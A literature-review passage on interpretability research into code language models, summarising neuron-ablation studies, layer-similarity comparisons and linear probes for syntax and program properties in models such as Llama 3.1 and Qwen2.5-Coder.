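Recent studies of newer open-weight models mostly examine where a model represents a programming language or the general purpose of a program. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) looked for neurons (single units inside a layer) that matter for one language. To score each neuron, they multiplied the size of its activation by the size of its effect on the model's prediction loss and averaged the result over code in that language.

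In Llama-3.1-8B, setting 315 neurons selected for Go to zero cut the share of Go problems the model solved within three attempts from 34.8% to 4.3%. Zeroing 315 random neurons left it at 32.9%. The method of selection matters a great deal. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) used a measure based on how evenly a neuron activates across languages and couldn't identify neurons specific to Java in Llama 3.1. Yin and colleagues found 1,008 with their own score, and zeroing them lowered the success rate on Java from 49.4% to 27.4%. When they selected Java neurons with the activation-based measure instead, zeroing them slightly raised the success rate.

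Yin and colleagues also compared whole layers by renaming the variables in a function and measuring how similar its average vector remained. Similarity was high in layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 31 to 43 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where versions of the same program in different languages also had similar vectors. Renaming leaves every dependence intact, so these layers would be a sensible place to look for representations of dependence that don't rely on names. But the average vectors could be similar because they reflect the program's topic. Comparing them with vectors for unrelated programs would help rule that out.

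In the same models, a linear probe for the type of syntax-tree node did best in the earliest layers, worst at layer 9 of Llama and layer 36 of Qwen, and better again towards the end. StarCoder and CodeLlama show a similar late rise on pairs in the same syntactic unit. These results conflict with those of Ma and colleagues, who found steady improvement for syntactic roles. Ma and colleagues' labels for syntactic roles depend more on context, whereas a token such as `if` or `+` is often enough to identify the type of its node, which would explain the high scores in the first layers.

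Middle layers that represent programs similarly across programming languages can still encode which language a program is written in. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), a linear probe identified the language almost perfectly at nearly every layer of three models.

### Relations not yet probed in newer models

No one seems to have published probes for def-use edges or control dependence in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. StarCoder and CodeLlama, both from 2023, are the newest models in the main study of those relations. CodeLlama is also the newest code model with a controlled probe for static types, although Lucchetti and Guha have steered type predictions in Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and Llama 3.2 3B.

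Researchers have probed newer models for other properties. Di Cicco probed Qwen3-4B to predict whether code would pass its tests, and Vasson and colleagues probed Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 for the roles of variables. In their 2026 paper *From Brewing to Resolution*, Chen and colleagues still cited Troshin and Chirkova's 2022 study as their example of earlier work on probing for code-specific properties.

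These probes need a model's hidden states, which anyone with enough computing power can collect from an open-weight model but only the developers can collect from a closed one. In 2023, Karmakar and Robbes couldn't include Codex or AlphaCode because they had no access to the models' weights.
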